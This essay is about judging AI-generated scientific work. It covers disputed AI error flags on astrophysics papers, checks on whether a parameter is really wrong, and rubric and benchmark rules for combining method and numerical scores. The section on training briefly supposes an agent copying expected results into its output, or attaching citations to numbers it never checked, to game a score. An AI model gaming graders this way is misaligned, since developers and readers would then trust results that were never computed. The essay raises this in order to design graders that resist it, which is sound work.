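In November 2026, Casey Handmer claimed in a widely shared post on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. According to the post, the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000.

Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, examined the claim (*In defense of astrophysics*, 2026) and found that the check on the 50,000 papers was shallow. It was a search for signs such as copied text, leftover chatbot phrases and retractions, and it turned up very little. The detailed check covered 659 papers, beginning with the 200 most cited. All 872 errors came from those 659 papers, an average of 1.3 major errors per paper.

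Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, read a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 simulation of how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time. Claude had objected that the simulation agreed with observations only if one mixed different calibrations, the formulas that convert an observed spectrum into a chemical abundance. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. He said Claude's correction relied too heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain.

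Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he co-wrote one of the studies that criticize its claim. The disagreement is about which reference value to trust and how overstated a claim can be before it counts as an error. Claude may have read the paper accurately and still been wrong to call this a major error.

Durrett concludes that many of the 872 flagged errors are the AI's own mistakes. We can't estimate how many from a few examples, particularly as Torrey chose papers he already knew. Experts could estimate the share of false flags to within about 14 percentage points by checking 50 flags chosen at random.

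Other projects have had better precision. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 mistakes that a GPT-5 system had reported in published AI papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. The researchers limited the system to objective mistakes and excluded judgments of significance or clarity. Even at that precision, about 146 of 872 reported errors would be false.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes a smaller effort. He used AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers in areas that interested him, and it flagged mistakes in five. He checked each one himself, and all five were real, including a faulty proof in a paper of his own. Mathematics is a favourable case because a proof contains everything needed to check it. He also checked the errors before announcing them, so a false alarm would have wasted only his time.

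Sorting flags by severity also helps. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) gives the results of AI checks on 656 mathematics papers posted online before August 2026. The checks found some kind of counterexample in 422. In 183 of these, the meaning was clear and only the literal wording failed, and in 200 the error had a simple repair. Only 39 papers had a central claim that needed reworking, so counting all 422 as wrong would have been very misleading.

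### What to check before calling a parameter wrong

These false alarms suggest that a reviewer who thinks a parameter is wrong should check the unit system, the convention, the reference value and the regime the author meant to simulate.

The unit system is the first thing to check because it can make a correct number look absurd. Song and colleagues' checker would flag a correct D written in square micrometres per second, and a human reviewer can make the same mistake. If a program measures length in multiples of the layer's thickness, the correct D is 10⁻⁹/(10⁻⁵)², or 10, which looks ten orders of magnitude too large.

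Conventions can cause smaller, more believable discrepancies. By symmetry, our 10-micrometre layer with one sealed face behaves like half of a 20-micrometre layer that is open on both faces. A paper might call the thickness 20 micrometres while its code correctly uses 10. A reviewer who put 20 into the formula for the sealed layer would get a share of 0.4% instead of 8.5% and might accuse the agent of a serious mistake. Checking how the paper defines the symbol would show which value belongs in the formula.

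The reference value has to be for the right substance, material and temperature, and it may be wrong or disputed. A reviewer who relied on the early measurement of Bicoid's diffusion in fly embryos would have called the later value more than 20 times too high. A reviewer can check the reference value against a second source that doesn't just repeat the first. If good sources disagree, the reviewer can say that the result depends on a disputed value, rather than that the value is wrong.

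A value that looks wrong may be intentional. A diffusion coefficient (D) of 10⁻⁵ m²/s is wrong for still water but can be reasonable for a lake, where currents and eddies spread a substance far faster than molecular diffusion does. An agent might also use a huge D to test that the program gives nearly 100% when diffusion is fast. The question, the text around the number and the name of the run usually show what was intended, and the reviewer should ask if they don't.

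Once a flag has passed these checks, the reviewer should write it so that someone else can repeat them quickly. For the diffusion run, the reviewer could write that the code sets D to 10⁻⁵ m²/s, that the source gives 10⁻⁵ cm²/s for this substance in water, and that correcting the unit changes the share from 99.95% to 8.5%. The author can check this in a few minutes. If the reviewer writes only that "the diffusion coefficient appears unphysical", the author has to work out what the problem is, and the claim is much harder to disprove.

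## How should credit be divided between theory and numbers?

After a reviewer confirms that the diffusion coefficient D is wrong by a factor of 10,000, the submission still needs a grade. Its equations are right and its code solves them, but nobody can use its answer. School examiners mark work like this every year and have detailed rules for it.

### How examiners mark a wrong number

In *Physics* (2022), from the Scottish Qualifications Authority, which then ran Scotland's school exams, a standard calculation is worth three marks: one for choosing a relationship that could lead to the answer, one for substituting the right values, and one for the final answer with its unit. Suppose a question gives a voltage of 7.5 volts and a current of 1.5 amperes and asks for the resistance, which is 5.0 ohms. A candidate who substitutes correctly but miscalculates the resistance as 4.0 ohms gets two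 marks. A candidate who copies the current as 1.55 gets only one, because a wrong substitution also rules out the mark for the final answer.

The penalty depends on the type of mistake and hardly at all on its size. Four of SQA's worked examples make this clear.

| Mistake | Effect on the answer | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 9.81 for the strength of gravity, when the data sheet gives 9.8 | None after rounding | 1 of 3 |
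| 2 × 10⁸ m/s for the speed of light, in place of 3 × 10⁸ | A third too small | 1 of 3 |
| 1.5 minutes entered as 1.5 seconds | 60 times too small | 2 of 3 |
| 4.85 million electronvolts entered as 4.85 million joules | 2.5 billion times too large | 1 of 4 |

The last candidate's answer has a particle moving more than 100 million times faster than light, and it gets the same single mark as the right answer. Under these rules, the diffusion slip would earn one mark out of three if the examiner treated D as a wrong constant, and two if they treated it as a missed conversion.

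Errors of theory usually lose more marks. A candidate who applies an equation that doesn't fit the situation gets nothing for that part of the question, even if the number comes out right. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* describes a similar arrangement, in which a candidate who misses a method mark also loses any later marks that depend on it. Correct theory is then a requirement for passing, however good the rest of the work is, while the numbers earn partial credit.

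The English exam board AQA is more lenient about numbers. Under its *A-level Physics Paper 3 Section A Mark scheme* (2023), candidates normally lose one mark for an arithmetic error, which includes copying a value wrongly from the question. For one question about a falling ball, AQA told examiners to ignore a wrong power of ten or mixed units when awarding the method mark. The candidate still needed the right speed to get the last mark.

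### Charging one mistake twice

A wrong number early in a calculation makes every later number wrong. Under the "error carried forward" rule, a candidate who uses the wrong value correctly can still earn the later marks. Cambridge International explains that without this rule, a candidate would lose marks more than once for the same mistake.

SQA applies the rule only to some mistakes. One of its questions asks for a car's acceleration and then for the force on the car. A candidate who uses 5 seconds for the time instead of the 9 given in the question gets one mark out of three for the acceleration. The resulting force is 1,400 newtons instead of 750, but the candidate still gets all three marks for it, making four out of six in total.

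In another question, a candidate uses the wrong radius for the Earth when calculating the strength of gravity at the International Space Station. The next part needs the same distance from the Earth's centre, and the candidate reuses the wrong value. The examiner deducts marks again because the distance was a step towards the first answer rather than the answer itself, and the candidate gets two out of six. The two candidates made much the same kind of mistake, and I can't see why the second should get half as many marks.

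A rubric for AI work can produce the same oddity. A rubric for the diffusion paper might have ten equally weighted items, including the value of D and four results that depend on it: the share that reaches the far face, the crossing time, the Damköhler number and the stated conclusion. If D is the only original error, the paper gets 50% when the grader marks each item independently, and 90% when the grader carries the error forward and deducts only for D. The higher figure is a fair estimate of how much of the work the agent did properly. A chemist could not tell from either figure that the conclusion is worthless.

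Under the instructions in the International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics* (2018), examiners award fewer marks for the work after a mistake if the mistake has made the question much simpler. They also withhold the mark for the final answer if the mistake leads to one that can't be true, such as a probability greater than 1.

The first limit fits the diffusion run well. With the wrong D, the reaction hardly matters, so the agent could have left it out and still written that nearly everything gets through. The second limit doesn't apply, since 99.95% is a possible share. A rule about impossible answers will miss most parameter errors, because they also produce possible answers.

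### A rubric that separates physics from arithmetic

Docktor, Dornfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing student written problem solutions*, developed a rubric for researchers who want to measure problem-solving skill by itself. A rater gives a written solution between 0 and 5 in each of five categories:

- useful description: whether the student has organised the information in the problem
- physics approach: whether the student has chosen suitable principles
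- specific application of physics: whether the student has applied them properly to this case
- mathematical procedures: whether the algebra and calculation are sound
- logical progression: whether the solution moves coherently towards its goal

The rater can also mark a category as not applicable, for example when a student clearly didn't need a diagram. When scoring later categories, the rater takes an earlier mistake as given, so a single error does not lower every score.

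In one sample problem, students must find the electric field that would accelerate carbon monoxide ions to 80,000 metres per second. The answer is 1,160 newtons per coulomb. A student chose the right principle and applied it correctly, but moved a 2 from the bottom of a fraction to the top, which by itself would make the field four times too large. The student got 5 for approach, 5 for application, 4 for mathematics and 4 for logic. Description did not apply, so the total was 18 out of 20, or 90%.

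The diffusion run would score at least as high. It would probably lose a point or two under useful description because D is wrong, leaving a total of 92% to 96%. A strict rater might deduct another point under logical progression, which partly concerns whether a solution fits what the solver knows about nature.

These scores resemble ordinary grades. Across 918 exam solutions from two large physics courses, the rubric scores had a correlation of 0.82 with grades from teaching assistants who had never seen the rubric. But the assistants had been trained to look for expert-like reasoning, so other graders might agree with the rubric less.

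The rubric has no category for checking one's own work. Docktor and colleagues interviewed eight students about their solutions and sorted the transcripts into 549 passages. Of these, 84 fit neither the rubric nor the interview questions, and half of those were about monitoring progress, evaluating the answer or checking units. Docktor and colleagues left self-checking out of the rubric because students and experts rarely write it down. An AI agent's logs often record it, so a grader of AI work could give credit for looking up D or estimating the crossing time by hand.

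### What partial credit measures

The case for partial credit is that it measures what the solver understands. SQA (2022) tells markers of one 2022 exam to add marks for the knowledge a candidate shows and not to subtract marks for errors. A final answer is a poor guide to that knowledge. Docktor and colleagues point out that experts facing a real problem often get a wrong answer, and that bad reasoning can lead to a right one. If one agent solves the correct equation and another guesses, but both report 99.95%, a grader who looks only at the number can't tell them apart.

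But the examiner already knows the resistance is 5.0 ohms, and nobody will build a circuit with the candidate's value, whereas people read a research paper to learn the answer. A chemist who wants to know whether the substance crosses the layer gains nothing from a correct derivation that was already in the textbook. Docktor and colleagues also say they did not design their rubric for assigning grades.

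Physics exams supply nearly every number, so a candidate who miscopies one has made a clerical slip that can reasonably be graded separately from the physics. A research agent has to find the diffusion coefficient D, judge whether the source applies and enter the value in the right units. If the agent thought 10⁻⁵ m²/s was a normal value for water, it lacks some knowledge of physics, and full marks for theory would overstate its understanding. Full marks for theory are fair if it knew the right value and mistyped the unit. The grader needs the logs to tell which happened.

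### Five ways to combine the same scores

PRBench, the test in which agents reproduce published physics papers, has separate scores for methodology, code, data accuracy and completeness. Qiu and colleagues combine them with weights of 5%, 30%, 60% and 5%. The best agent scored 78, 43, 21 and 92, so its overall score is

0.05 × 78 + 0.30 × 43 + 0.60 × 21 + 0.05 × 92 = 34

Suppose a grader gives the diffusion run full marks for everything except data, which gets zero. The table applies five rules to both sets of scores. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root.

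| Rule | Best agent on PRBench | Diffusion run |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench's weights | 34 | 40 |
| Equal weights | 58.5 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 0 |
| Lowest of the four scores | 21 | 0 |
| At least 90 on all four | Fail | Fail |

With equal weights, a run that can't be used to answer its question gets 75, a good mark in most courses. PRBench's weights penalize bad numbers much more, but the diffusion run still scores above the best agent's average. Its actual score would probably be a little higher than 40, because Qiu and colleagues' graders also consider whether the data have the right trend.

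If a run scores zero for data and full marks for everything else, its weighted average is 100 minus the percentage weight for data. A grader who wants such a run to fail therefore has to choose the weight and the pass mark together. Data must count for more than 50% of the grade if the pass mark is 50, and more than 30% if the pass mark is 70.

The 5% weight for methodology suits PRBench, where the paper supplies the theory. It would be too low for a task in which the agent had to work out which equations to use, because an agent with sound theory and a failed calculation would still have done something difficult.

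The rule can also change which agent looks better. Qiu and colleagues' bottom three agents have similar overall scores, and their order changes when the lowest score determines the grade.

| Model | PRBench's weights | Equal weights | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.5 | 43.9 | 8.9 |
| Minimax 2.7 | 18.0 | 42.0 | 10.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.9 | 36.7 | 10.6 |

DeepSeek ranks first on both averages but last when each model is judged by its lowest score, which is data accuracy for all three. The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance, so I wouldn't conclude that GLM-5 is better at numbers. Because the ranking changes with the scoring rule, it isn't robust enough to report without that rule.

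These figures come from scores already averaged over many runs, which doesn't affect a weighted average but does affect the other rules. An agent that scored 100 for code and 0 for data on one task, and the reverse on another, would average 50 for both code and data, although its lowest score was 0 each time. A grader should therefore apply the lowest-score rule or a gate to each run before averaging. Qiu and colleagues do this with their gate, which counts a run as a success only if all four scores exceed 90%.

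### Reporting the physics separately

Some benchmarks avoid choosing weights by leaving physical correctness out of the total score. In *PhysCodeBench*, which tests simulated three-dimensional scenes, a program can earn 100 points, none of which requires a direct measurement of the physics. It gets 25 for running without an error, up to 25 for producing a proper video file, and up to 50 for how well the video matches the request and how smoothly things move.

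That measurement appears beside the total. For the 200 test scenes, experts wrote 436 tests that read positions and speeds from inside the simulator. One test requires a dropped ball to rebound to between 60% and 95% of its original height. A ball with the wrong bounciness would fail, so the test can catch a parameter error that a smooth video would not reveal. The experts wrote each test from the request alone, without looking at any code, so a faulty program could not influence the standard it has to meet.

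The two measures rank systems differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got a total of 35.9 points and passed 23.8% of the physical tests. A smaller open model with extra training got slightly fewer points, 35.4, but passed 28.9% of the tests. Choosing between them by total points would therefore favor the model that did worse on the physical tests.

Even a separate physics score can reflect bad code as well as bad physics, because a program that crashes fails all of its physical tests. To tell these apart, the team also checked momentum, energy and the acceleration of falling objects in completed runs, with a 5% tolerance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only 35.3% of these checks, so crashes explain just part of its low score.

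The GAUGE study of video generators goes further and separates the form of a law from its parameters. Wang and colleagues could therefore report that a pendulum followed the right equation almost perfectly but swung at little more than half the right speed. An average of the two results would have hidden what was wrong. Of the nine datasets and benchmarks they compare, only GAUGE and IRIS fully cover both the form of the equation and the accuracy of the parameters.

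### How simulation engineers rate an input with no source

An examiner compares an answer with the right one, but engineers who simulate a rocket or a reactor usually don't have a right answer, so they rate the evidence behind the simulation instead.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, treats input pedigree as a separate factor. The first edition (2008) had eight factors, each with levels from 0 to 4. The table gives the levels for input pedigree and what might earn each one in the diffusion example.

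| Level | Evidence for the inputs | For D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough to judge | A bare number in the code |
| 1 | Informal documentation | A comment that reads "typical value for water" |
| 2 | Formal documentation | A reference to a published table, with the unit |
| 3 | Agreement with experiments on similar problems | A measurement of this substance in water |
| 4 | Agreement with data from the real system | A measurement in the actual layer |

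The rating measures how much checking is left for the reader, so an input with no stated source gets 0, even if the value is correct. If an agent recalls D from memory, a reader can't tell whether it is right without looking it up.

A high level doesn't guarantee that a value is correct either. An agent could cite a good table for D and still enter 10⁻⁵ in the wrong unit. A reviewer would have to compare the table with the code before giving the input level 2, but one in a hurry might only check that there was a citation.

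The Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which William Oberkampf, Martin Pilch and Timothy Trucano published at Sandia National Laboratories in 2007, has six elements, each graded from 0 to 3: geometric detail, physics and material models, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. At level 0 the assessment rests on the analyst's judgment, and at level 3 it includes independent review.

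Inputs have no element of their own, so an unsourced D affects several elements. It weakens the material model, because nobody can tell what data the value is based on. It also matters for solution verification, which depends partly on whether someone other than the analyst has checked the code's inputs and outputs. If the agent never varied D, the uncertainty analysis is at level 0. Code verification could still be at level 3, because the solver does solve the equation.

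Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano recommend reporting the lowest, average and highest levels when a summary is needed. If the diffusion run's levels are 2, 1, 3, 1, 0 and 0, in the order above, the summary is 0, 1.2 and 3. The range shows that some parts were checked carefully and others not at all, whereas the average alone could also describe a simulation that was mediocre throughout.

### Weighted average, gate or two grades?

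A grader can combine method and numbers in a weighted average, require acceptable numbers to pass, or give one grade for the method and another for whether the result is usable. The best choice depends on what the grade is for.

To measure capability, I would report separate grades for each part of the work and leave out the average. A gate doesn't distinguish agents well when most attempts fail. Every agent scored zero under Qiu and colleagues' gate, so the strongest and weakest looked identical. A weighted average does separate them, but it doesn't show a developer what to improve. The best agent averaged 34, with 78 for methodology and 21 for data. An agent that scored 34 on everything would have the same average but need different improvements.

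Gates become more useful as systems improve. GPT-6 Astra passed every numerical test in 39% of its attempts at FrontierPhysics, a rate that can rise or fall enough to be informative.

An editor has to accept a paper, reject it or ask for changes, and a single score, like those experts gave Denario's AI-written papers, doesn't help with that choice. A weighted average also lets good writing and tidy records make up for a false conclusion. Correct claims should be a condition of publication, because readers will rely on them.

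The pass/fail requirement should cover only what the conclusion depends on. None of the 135 papers in Lee and colleagues' study passed every item on its three lists, so an editor who required that would have rejected them all. A second grade for method still helps the editor decide whether to ask for a corrected run or reject the paper.

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Any credit for theory therefore affects which parts of the task the model learns to work on.

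Suppose the diffusion slip occurs in one run in ten and the agent could always prevent it by looking up D. The lookup would then raise the average score by 2.5 points out of 100 with equal weights, 6 with PRBench's weights, and 10 with a gate. If each lookup takes time that the agent could spend on easier points, an agent trained with equal weights may learn to skip it.

A gate has the opposite problem on hard tasks. Developers often compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If an agent passes 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail and get zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Partial credit would let it learn from the better failed attempts.

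An agent can also earn credit for correct numbers without computing them. Under PRBench's weights, an agent that obtained the expected data and copied them into the output file would score 60, more than the 40 for an honest run with the wrong D. Qiu and colleagues reduce this risk by withholding the reference results until the agent has finished and by having the grading agent look for fabricated outputs. Without those precautions, training on such a score would reward copying.

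The training method eventually needs one number, so the two grades have to be combined. A reasonable compromise is to cap the credit for method. If an unusable result can earn at most 30 points out of 100, a correct D is worth the other 70, and a failed attempt with good theory still scores better than one with bad theory. The figure of 30 is a guess that developers would have to test.

### Does a one-line fix deserve a lighter grade?

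Correcting the diffusion run only requires replacing 10⁻⁵ with 10⁻⁹, while a simulation with the wrong equations might need a complete rewrite. It seems unfair to give both the same grade, and anyone continuing the work would much rather start from the diffusion run.

I think how easily an error can be fixed matters when deciding what to do next, but it is a poor measure of how reliable the submission is. A reader of the uncorrected paper gets the wrong answer whether the fix is short or long. The length of the fix also doesn't depend on the type of error. In PRBench, a missing factor of i ruined a whole array of results, and few people would call that error minor just because one line would have fixed it.

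Most of the work in repairing a simulation usually comes before and after the edit itself. Experts corrected AI-written simulations during the development of the *PhysCodeBench* benchmark. Of the 520 corrections later used for training, 28% concerned badly chosen parameters. Checking and revising the code took about 35 minutes for each example kept, largely because the experts had to rerun the simulation and inspect the result every time.

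A one-line fix can also expose a second problem, such as a grid that was fine enough only for the wrong parameter. Suppose the diffusion code uses a grid with four steps of 2.5 micrometres. With the wrong D, the concentration is almost the same everywhere, and the code gives the share to within a thousandth of a percentage point. With the right D and a reaction rate of 1,000 per second, the concentration falls steeply over about one micrometre, and the corrected code gives a share of 0.046% instead of the true 0.009%.

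The grade should describe the submission as it stands, and the reviewer should record the needed correction separately. If the author corrects D, reruns the code and revises the conclusion, the reviewer can give the new version full marks. An author whose error was trivial loses little time this way, and readers don't have to trust a correction that nobody has run.

### A proposed scale

The scale below is a proposal. It gives each submission two grades, and the grader never averages them.

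The first grade is for method, which the grader judges as if the inputs were correct. This applies the "error carried forward" rule to the whole submission.

| Method | When to give it |
|---|---|
| 3 | The equations suit the question and the code solves them accurately |
| 2 | The equations suit the question, but the code or numerical solution has a fault |
| 1 | The general approach is sensible, but the equations leave out or misstate something important |
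| 0 | The equations can't answer the question, or the agent has no working calculation |

The second grade is for the result. It depends on the claims the paper makes, and the grader gives the lowest grade that applies.

| Result | When to give it | Diffusion example |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | The inputs that matter have sources, the grader has compared them with the code, and no known error changes a claim | D is 10⁻⁹ m²/s, with a source, and the share is 8.5% |
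| Usable in part | An error spoils some claims, but the answer to the main question survives | The concentration at the open face is 1,000 times too high, so the amounts are wrong but the share is right |
| Unconfirmed | An input that matters has no source, and the grader hasn't been able to check it | D is 10⁻⁹ m²/s, with no source |
| Not usable | The answer to the main question is wrong, or the run would have given much the same answer whatever the truth was | D is 10⁻⁵ m²/s and the share is 99.95% |

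The diffusion run with the unit slip gets a 3 for method and is marked "not usable". A developer learns from the 3 that the agent can set up the problem, and a chemist learns from the mark not to rely on the answer. If the code also had a flipped sign, the method score would be 2 and the run would still be marked "not usable". An agent that treated the far face as open would get a 1 for method, even if it had looked up D carefully.

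The result grade has no threshold such as "within a factor of ten", because a small error can change the answer when a larger one would not. The grader has to work out how the error affects the claim, which takes longer than measuring its size but tells readers what they need to know.

The label "unconfirmed" is borrowed from engineers, who rate the evidence for an input. Without it, the grader would have to guess whether an unsourced value was right, and might call a correct number an error. The author can easily improve an "unconfirmed" grade by adding a source that the grader can open. The grader should open it, because otherwise an agent in training could learn to attach a citation to any number.

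"Not usable" also covers runs that reach the right conclusion by luck, as the faulty diffusion run would if the true reaction rate were 1 per second.

Below the two grades, the grader adds a sentence describing the repair, such as "Change D to 10⁻⁹ m²/s, refine the grid and rerun." This records when an error is easy to fix, so an editor can ask for the correction and a developer can count how often such small slips occur.

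To measure capability, a benchmark could report the average method grade alongside the percentage of usable results. A journal could publish only papers with a usable result, and require partly usable papers to remove the failed claims first. For training, a usable result could earn 100 points and any other result 10 times its method grade, which gives the cap of 30.

Nobody has tested this scale. The boundary between "usable in part" and "not usable" depends on which question the grader considers the main one, and reviewers may disagree about that, as the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed about how significant a criticism was. Asking the author to state the main question and the precision it needs before the first run would remove some of that disagreement. It would also stop an agent from choosing a question to fit the 99.95% figure after seeing it.
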